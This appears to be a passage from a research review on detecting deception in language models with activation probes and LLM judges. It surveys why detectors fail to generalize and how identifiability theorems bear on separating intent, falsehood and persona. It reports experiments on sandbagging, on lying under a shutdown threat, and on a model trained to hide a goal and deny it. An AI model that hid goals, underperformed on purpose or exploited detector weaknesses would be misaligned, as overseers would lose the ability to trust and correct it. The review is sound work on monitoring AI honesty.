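Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of instruction affects a probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. In Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instruction explained 71.0%.

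They then tested the probes on ten datasets from earlier work, using responses that Gemma itself had written. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column shows each dataset's best result from probes trained on instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Test data | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
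| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The single instruction pair that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. The scores in the last column are biased upward, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. Their choices still reflected more than luck, since the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

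Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, since the instruction matters much more than the facts, but the same pattern would appear if the probes detected the instruction itself. Changing the instruction changes what the probe's label means, while the label stays the same when the facts change. The result does rule out a probe that mostly recognizes particular facts.

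The finding that different kinds of deception need different probes also has two possible explanations. Deception might be several latent variables under one name. Or it might be a single variable with different correlates in each dataset, in which case the best probe for a dataset would be the one whose correlates matched that dataset's. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which is consistent with both explanations.

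### Role-play and fiction

In von Klinski and colleagues' experiment, some probes that had separated true from false answers could no longer do so when both came with a role-play instruction. *Position* (2026) tested probes on other responses without deceptive intent, such as sarcasm, translations of a deceptive line, and answers in the voice of an alien or a medieval peasant. The probes often flagged these responses as deceptive.

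Whether these responses are mistakes depends on which concept the detector is meant to identify. Flagging a sarcastic remark is a false positive if the target is deception, but correct if the target is any statement the speaker believes to be false. To judge a response the model gives while playing a medieval peasant, we need to know whether the model still believes the modern view.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied the probes to false claims that the persona would have accepted, such as the claim that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1.

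| Change to Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Training on the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The emergent misalignment score concerns false claims about historical atrocities, not a persona's beliefs. Prompting a model to adopt a persona also changed its answers but had little effect on how it represented the truth.

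So a model playing a historical character usually seems to keep its own view of the facts, and many role-played falsehoods would count as lies under the Liars' Bench definition. A lie detector that flags them is correct, but the flag isn't evidence that the model aims to mislead. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes might track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear. Their result also concerns facts about the world. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen, which suggests that a model's beliefs about its own identity may be easier to change.

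Detectors also flag text that is not deceptive under any definition. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson, with a prompt that favours protecting the company's reputation. It answers truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the original instruction-pair probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may respond when an answer departs from what the role requires. The same probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

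Another objection is that the distinction between playing a deceptive character and being deceptive may not apply to language models. A human actor has a character of their own to return to when the acting stops. Language models first learn to imitate many writers, and later training makes one helpful persona the default. It isn't clear that this default persona is the model's real one, or that a model playing a deceptive persona would drop it if the stakes became real.

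### Scores below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it means the probe consistently scores honest responses higher than deceptive ones. Moustafa and colleagues found an example on Liars' Bench. They trained probes on benchmark-style data plus fabrications from DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the network. The last column is for probes trained on part of the test dataset, using activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

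| Test data | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the test dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The original Liars' Bench study also found an AUROC of 0.12 on the knowledge-report data for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Moustafa and colleagues infer that models represent direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

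A simpler possible explanation is that these probes give low scores to denials of knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama in this dataset are such denials. Ranking responses only by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, and the reverse ranking would give 0.084. A probe that gave low scores to denials could therefore do as badly as these probes did, even if it had no information about lying. Training on fabrications might produce such a probe, since fabrications tend to be confident and detailed, unlike "I don't know".

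Neither more flexible probes nor SAE features solved the problem. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression using ordinary activations had an average AUROC of 0.50 across the four datasets, compared with 0.48 using SAE features. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option for any dataset.

EleutherAI also found reversals when it tested five linear probes on 28 datasets after the Aletheia contest. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly below chance on at least one. The contest's own baselines were also inconsistent. On the same set of scenarios, called Iris, one baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on a Qwen model and 0.475 on a Nemotron model. On a harder set, Notus, it scored between 0.46 and 0.62 on the contest's three models.

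EleutherAI's final entry relied mainly on a second language model that read the conversation and checked the claims in it. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the entry's average score only from 0.926 to 0.945.

Judges that read text also respond to correlates of deception. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologizes for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Because the replies are identical, their text can't help a judge tell the lies from the honest replies, yet three judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess whether Gemma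 could answer each question.

A detector that fails on new data was relying at least partly on something whose relationship to the label has changed. The model may still have a stable representation of deception. Probes trained on a test dataset often score highly, which shows that the activations contain enough information to separate its labels, though these probes could also be using correlates.

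### Lies that models wrote themselves

These failures may occur because many detectors are trained on text the model did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They collected about 200,000 responses written by open models in 12 settings, including flattery, pressure to hide an ability, and false explanations of an answer.

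Researchers first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 used the full record to judge whether the second was a lie. This changed about a quarter of the original labels.

The detectors were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, not probes. They were trained to answer whether the response in a transcript was a lie, using about 5,000 examples for each set of lie types. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types from the training data, but the AUROC on other types reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets did not help.

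A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability (denying the ability to draw with text characters) also worked on another (deliberately bad chess moves), but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer depended more on surface similarity than on deceptive intent.

Training a detector on a model's own lies does not by itself make the detector general, nor does it remove the correlates of deception. In the chess example, the prompt for the lie includes a threat to shut the model down if it plays too well, while the prompt for the honest answer contains no threat. A detector could learn to recognize the threat rather than the lie.

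Some of the failure may be due to wrong labels rather than to the detectors. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may not have access to the reason for its answer, in which case a false explanation is a mistake rather than a lie. For instance, a model might choose an answer because it had a star next to it, then explain the choice by the content of the question. This could happen if the part of the network that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect. Other supposed lies may be reflexes, or may reflect beliefs that changed with the prompt. These possibilities resemble Smith and colleagues' objections.

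Larger models did much better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. That result also needs some caution because the labels came from another large language model, and the two models may agree on which transcripts look like lies even when both are wrong.

### Directions that transfer

If training data contain both deception and its correlates, several directions may fit the data equally well, but only some will work on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the directions that generalize. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the Roleplaying dataset and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

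They started with the top 100 principal components of the training activations and searched for a small subset of directions on which a probe trained only on role-play would do well on the new data. The search used labels from the test datasets to choose the directions, but not to set the probe's weights. The probe needed between 7 and 14 directions. In another version, a language model described each direction based on its highest- and lowest-scoring texts and judged whether the direction seemed general enough to transfer. This version used no test data and kept 19 directions.

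| Probe | Reporting on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Directions chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a second insider-trading test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

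The role-play data therefore contained enough information to train a much better probe, but an ordinary probe trained on the data did not use it. Selecting the directions with the largest weights in the ordinary probe did not help, which suggests that the probe relied most on features specific to role-play scenarios. These results support the idea that probes often fail because training chooses the wrong direction among several that fit the data.

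Successful transfer to these datasets does not show that the better directions represent deception. In Roleplaying, the deceptive answer also serves the assigned character's goal, and the same is broadly true of hiding an illegal trade or failing a test on purpose. A direction that represents serving the assigned goal could work on all of these datasets. Any correlate that the training and test sets share can produce successful transfer, however many test sets there are.

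Varying a detector's training examples is useful only if it breaks the link between deception and a correlate. The examples might include fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but if all the lies are told under pressure and the honest answers are not, the detector can still learn to detect pressure.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) deliberately varies some of the correlates. Its 163,016 transcripts include games, instructions to lie, and personas, with labels for whether the model knowingly stated a falsehood. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately. The first answer and the follow-up answer can each be honest or deceptive, so an earlier lie doesn't imply that the final answer is a lie. Several families of examples also include text from other sources, so that a probe can't use authorship as a shortcut.

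*Telling FIBS* reports that probes trained on these data detect sabotage and deception that the model never puts into words. This is the strongest evidence here that better data can make probes more general, and it is evidence against blaming the earlier failures on a limit of linear probes. But the labels still concern known falsehoods, so training does not teach a probe to distinguish a lie meant to mislead from a falsehood that everyone involved understands as fiction.

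## Which theorems' assumptions hold for deception in a language model

The latent variables we assume determine whether data could separate a lie from an openly fictional falsehood. Three concepts, which can occur in any combination, cover most of the disputed cases: intending to mislead, saying something one believes to be false, and having an assigned persona.

| Intent | Falsehood | Persona | Example |
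|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | An ordinary honest answer |
| Yes | No | No | A true statement chosen to mislead |
| No | Yes | No | Sarcasm, or a game of "wrong answers only" |
| No | No | Yes | A true answer in character |
| Yes | Yes | No | A plain lie |
| Yes | No | Yes | A true but misleading answer in character |
| No | Yes | Yes | A character's false claim in a story the user asked for |
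| Yes | Yes | Yes | A lie to the user in character |

A dataset that compares ordinary answers with lies told in character uses only the first and last rows, where all three concepts agree.

### The verdicts

The next table shows whether the main assumptions hold when the target concept is intent to mislead. "Possible" means that a researcher could choose data that satisfy the assumption. Several verdicts would be more favorable for known falsehood, which is an easier target.

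| Theorems | Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variables | Latent variables are independent within each dataset | Not met | Persona, motive, length and tone vary together |
| Auxiliary variables | Datasets differ in enough ways | Possible for a few concepts | iVAE has to cover every latent variable |
| Filtered datasets | The base may have any distribution | Met | Correlations are allowed |
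| Filtered datasets | Filters are diverse | Possible | Five datasets can cover three concepts |
| Filtered datasets | Each filter depends only on its own concepts | Doubtful | People infer intent from falsehood and persona |
| Interventions | Perfect intervention on persona | Possible | Researchers can assign personas at random |
| Interventions | Perfect intervention on intent | Not met | A prompt changes several things at once |
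| Interventions | Every latent variable is a target | Not met | There are far too many |
| Counterfactual pairs | Only the target and its effects change | Possible for framing and content, doubtful for intent | Changing intent usually means changing the context |
| Structural sparsity | Each concept affects something the other does not | Not met | A persona can affect every sentence that a lie affects |
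| Mechanism sparsity | Each instruction changes few concepts | Doubtful | Instructions to deceive also change content and tone |
| Sparse shifts | Each concept sometimes changes while any other stays fixed | Possible | This requires misleading truths and harmless falsehoods |
| SAE uniqueness | Concepts rarely occur together | Not met | Deception and its correlates often do |
| SAE uniqueness | Any two concepts sometimes occur apart | Met | See the first table |
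| SAE uniqueness | The concept is common | Possible | Ordinary text has too few cases |
| Next-token prediction | Token vectors are diverse | Met | Vocabularies are large |
| Next-token prediction | The text reveals the concept | Not met | The same words can be honest or deceptive |

### Independence and co-occurrence

Researchers can easily remove some of the dependence within a dataset, for example by assigning personas at random within both the honest and the deceptive texts. *Telling FIBS* has equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, controls for length and number of messages, and allows at most 8,000 transcripts from any one family. But iVAE requires all the latent variables, including topic, tone and confidence, to be independent given the label, and nobody can balance all of them.

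The definition of the label can also make concepts dependent, as with the automatic judge that flagged any text containing deception or role-play. If the label "lie" requires both intent and falsehood, no text without the label can contain both, so intent and falsehood are negatively correlated among those texts even if they are independent overall.

For SAEs, the main obstacle is that deception and role-play often occur together. Joshi and colleagues object instead to the classical conditions on dictionaries, because they consider near-perpendicular vectors unrealistic for language models, where concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are highly correlated. But how often two concepts occur together does not determine the angle between their vectors. Deception and role-play could have perpendicular vectors and still nearly always occur together, so the condition on the dictionary could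 hold while the condition on co-occurrence failed.

The assumptions behind the results on next-token prediction are closest to holding for concepts that are visible in the text. Liu and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty about 27 word-level contrasts remained once the model's representation was known, and found less in the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models than in Pythia-70M. Larger models may therefore better satisfy the assumption that this uncertainty is small for contrasts like these, but they still cannot determine a speaker's intent from a text that contains no evidence of it.

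### Interventions on intent

An instruction to mislead the user changes any intent to deceive, but it also changes the wording of the prompt, what counts as obeying it, and usually the truth of the answer. The problem is worse when the persona supplies the reason to deceive, because persona is then a cause of intent, and soft interventions leave intent mixed with persona.

Discarding every transcript in which the persona changed along with the intent would not fix this, because it would be the circular reasoning that Jørgensen and colleagues warn against. If researchers keep only the transcripts where intent alone seems to have changed, those transcripts will look like the result of an intervention on intent alone, whatever the prompt did.

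An experiment in *Telling FIBS* comes closer to changing what a model hides while keeping its words the same. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal when asked. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, a probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of denials of the same goal to free-tier customers. The probe also rarely flagged honest denials of other goals to enterprise customers, so it was not simply detecting the enterprise tier.

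The paper suggests that the free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, changing the tier altered the model's belief about itself, rather than altering its intent while its beliefs stayed fixed. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can use information absent from the denial, but it is not a perfect intervention on intent.

### A design with five datasets

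The filter theorem of Rajendran and colleagues is more promising, because it allows the concepts to be correlated. Let i, f and p be the levels of intent, falsehood and persona in a text, and let the filter noise have variance 1. The matrix M has a row for each filtered dataset, with a 1 for every concept the dataset is filtered on and a 0 for the others.

Suppose first that a researcher has a base dataset and a single deception dataset, which selects for all three concepts at level 1. M then has one row, (1, 1, 1), and its rank is 1 instead of the required 3. The log-density ratio between the two datasets is

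−½[(i − 1)² + (f − 1)² + (p − 1)²] + constant.

This ratio depends only on a text's distance from the point (1, 1, 1). A text with one extra unit of intent has the same ratio as a text with one extra unit of persona, and any rotation of the concepts around that point fits equally well. The data can identify at most the bundle of all three concepts. Adding ten more datasets that select for all three at other levels would leave the rank at 1.

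Filtering on each concept separately raises the rank to 3, but the theorem requires at least four filtered datasets. An obvious fourth is one that filters on intent and falsehood together, since this describes ordinary lies. Let the single-concept filters use level 2 and the lie filter level 1. If g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the four log-density ratios, the only combination that cancels all the squares, apart from multiples of it, is

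g₁ + g₂ − g₄ = i + f + constant.

Persona does not appear, so the assumption fails. Only one dataset filters on persona, and no second level is available for comparison. Changing the levels of the other filters would not help. (This does not prove that persona cannot be recovered. Rajendran and colleagues expect that a stronger proof could manage with one dataset fewer, under suitable assumptions.)

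The design works if the fourth filter covers all three concepts at new levels.

| Dataset | Intent level | Falsehood level | Persona level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No filter | No filter | No filter |
| Intent | 2 | No filter | No filter |
| Falsehood | No filter | 2 | No filter |
| Persona | No filter | No filter | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now g₁ + g₂ + g₃ − g₄ = i + f + p + constant, which contains every concept. If the last dataset had used level 2 for persona, p would have dropped out again. The three single-concept datasets also satisfy the other diversity condition, which requires that, for every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not the second.

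The filtered datasets have to be selected from the base. If researchers obtain the lies by adding an instruction that never occurs in the base, the log-density ratio will also reflect the instruction. It is better to build the base first, using prompts that produce all eight combinations in the first table, and then rate the texts and select from them. The base does not have to be balanced. Selecting for intent will raise the share of falsehoods, since people who want to mislead often lie, but the theorem allows this as long as the raters ignore falsehood when they judge intent.

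The ratings also have to be on a graded scale. If intent is either 0 or 1, then i² = i, and the ratio 2i − i²/2 simplifies to 1.5i, so the squares that the proof relies on add no information. Persona has a natural scale, such as how far a character departs from the default assistant, but a scale for intent is harder to define. Raters also have to be equally accurate in every dataset that filters on a given concept. The version of the theorem that allows their accuracy to differ requires seven datasets instead of five.

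However, the number of datasets is not the main difficulty. If the intent filter depends only on intent, then g₁ already isolates intent from all other concepts, including falsehood and persona, although it cannot distinguish a text above level 2 from one equally far below. The theorem's advantage is that the learner does not have to be told which dataset filters on which concept, but the researcher who chose the filters already knows this.

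### Pairs for the shift autoencoder

The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues requires pairs of texts in which, for any two varying concepts, the second sometimes changes without the first. With three concepts, this is possible even if no pair changes only one. Compare an ordinary honest answer with each of the following:

- a plain lie, which changes intent and falsehood;
- a harmless falsehood in a story, which changes falsehood and persona;
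- a true but misleading answer in character, which changes intent and persona.

Each concept stays fixed in one kind of pair while the other two concepts change, so the condition holds. The shifts also span all three dimensions.

The sizes of the changes matter just as much. If each concept rises from 0 to 1 when it changes, the learner can use one coordinate for each kind of pair. For example, ½(i + f − p) changes by 1 in the pairs with plain lies and stays the same in the others. Three such coordinates average one change per pair, whereas the true concepts average two. Sparsity would therefore favour "plain lie", "harmless story" and "misleading character" over the concepts the researcher wanted.

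The theorem excludes this by requiring the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. The lemma behind the proof uses a weaker condition, that no weighted sum of the concepts that change stays at zero with positive probability. Intent can therefore be a yes-or-no variable, as long as falsehood and persona vary by degree. If two of the three were yes-or-no variables, their difference could stay at zero when both changed.

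Misleading truths are the easiest examples to leave out, because many datasets treat deception as lying. Without them, intent changes only when falsehood does, and the learner can again fit the data with a mixed coordinate. If harmless falsehoods were still present, the detector for intent would be correct, but the steering vector for intent could also lower falsehood. If harmless falsehoods were missing too, intent and falsehood would always change together, and the detector would also fail.

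Pairs that change intent are harder to write than to describe. For example, a car seller might truthfully say that the car passed its inspection last month. A writer could make this statement misleading by adding that the brakes have failed since then and that the seller hopes the buyer won't find out. The seller's words stay the same, but the context now includes a secret and a mention of brakes. If these always accompany intent, a learner cannot separate them from it. The researcher would need further pairs, such as one in which the seller knows about the brakes and tells the buyer.

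### What better data cannot repair

The five-dataset design cannot correct a mixed filter, and the raters' mistake can be detected from the data only if it is inconsistent. Suppose that the raters of the intent dataset treat falsehood as partial evidence and select on i + 0.5f, while a second group selects the last dataset using i + 0.2f. The second filter equals u − 0.3f, where u = i + 0.5f is the learned concept, so its square contains the product uf. The model allows no such products, so it cannot fit all five datasets. Using separate groups of raters is therefore a useful check, although both groups could share the same bias.

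The definition of deception also limits what can be identified, because every lie contains a falsehood, meaning a statement the speaker believes is false. A researcher can collect lies without a persona but not lies without a falsehood. Any filter for lies is therefore also a filter for falsehoods, and a design that lists the two as separate concepts violates the theorem's pair condition however much data it uses. A researcher can instead identify intent and falsehood separately and define lying as their combination. If each is either 0 or 1, a detector can add them and flag any total above 1.5. This doesn't work on a graded scale, because strong intent with no falsehood can have the same total as a moderate lie.

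The parts may need dividing further. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, which they establish by asking the assistant each question five times. By this definition, a flat-earther persona lies about the shape of the Earth even if it is sincere in character. *Telling FIBS* instead refers to the active persona's belief when it suggests that a free-tier persona might believe its own denial. The two beliefs are the same in most training data, so most of that data cannot separate them.

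A model's intent may not always have a definite value to recover. Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs and aims to a system when this helps predict its behavior. A true belief and an aim to mislead might explain a false answer, but so might a false belief caused by the prompt and an aim to inform. Experiments in other situations can rule out some explanations, but Smith and colleagues think that several may make the same predictions in every situation of interest, with no further fact to determine which is correct. Identifiability theorems assume that the latent variable has a true value, so they cannot settle whether intent has one.

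A real difference in behaviour also need not correspond to a direction in the network. Smith and colleagues compare deception with the discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any internal feature for them. They also expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms. Rajendran and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing function, so their theorem could still recover a concept that activations encode nonlinearly. A linear probe might not detect such a concept, and the shift autoencoder assumes linear encoding.

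Finally, the guarantees assume unlimited data. If one ordinary response in a thousand is meant to mislead, a researcher has to rate about a million responses to find a thousand examples, and combinations such as misleading truths told in character will be even rarer. Prompting for rare cases makes them more common in the base, but the guarantee then covers only prompted deception.

### Whether varied data are enough without the theorems

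Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend using the theory as a guide. They argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Observations support claims about association, while interventions on a network support claims about average effects over the prompts tested. Causal representation learning specifies which variables researchers can recover from activations and under what assumptions. On this view, the theorems are useful even when their conditions fail, because researchers can use them to identify which further data or assumptions a claim depends on.

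The alternative is to collect varied labelled data, train a probe and test it on new kinds of deception. Jayabahu's results show that this can work well without any theorem about latent variables. On a model trained by reward to play the game with allies and rivals, truth probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000 for all three training seeds. They were also trained on about twice as many examples, so the experiment does not measure how much of the gain came from separating the truth from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu adds that mixed training rules out the prescribed answer but does not identify a unique direction for truth.

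von Klinski and colleagues reached a similar result with several correlates. In one test, earlier examples in the prompt made a false answer more likely than the true one. In another, a persona privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but had no instruction to express it. In a third, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A simple linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It did not need a separate training set for every correlate. But the researchers had to think of the correlates before they could test for them, which is also what the theorems would have required.

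The benefit of more training data is another reason for optimism. In *Telling FIBS*, probes for detecting sabotage were still improving at about 153,000 training examples. The training labels came almost entirely from falsehoods that contradicted something in the conversation or a well-known fact, but the probes also worked on falsehoods that depend on what the model itself believes. On politically sensitive questions, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Results were more mixed on eight models with hidden goals, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

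These results are strong evidence that researchers can build a useful detector of known falsehoods without satisfying any theorem's assumptions. They offer less support for detecting intent, which *Telling FIBS* leaves out because it is hard to label. Natarajan and colleagues recommend working on intent directly, by defining the types that matter for a particular threat instead of collecting facts from more domains. That would give researchers a clearer target, but they would still need examples in which intent varies separately from the instruction that produced it.

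The two approaches differ most over how much reassurance a dataset's size and variety provide. Mueller and colleagues suggest that researchers with a large enough dataset may not have to collect data for particular concepts. A large collection of text will contain every combination of tense and sentiment. But a deception dataset with a million honest answers, stories and lies could still contain no true statements that mislead, and a test set with the same gap would not reveal the problem.
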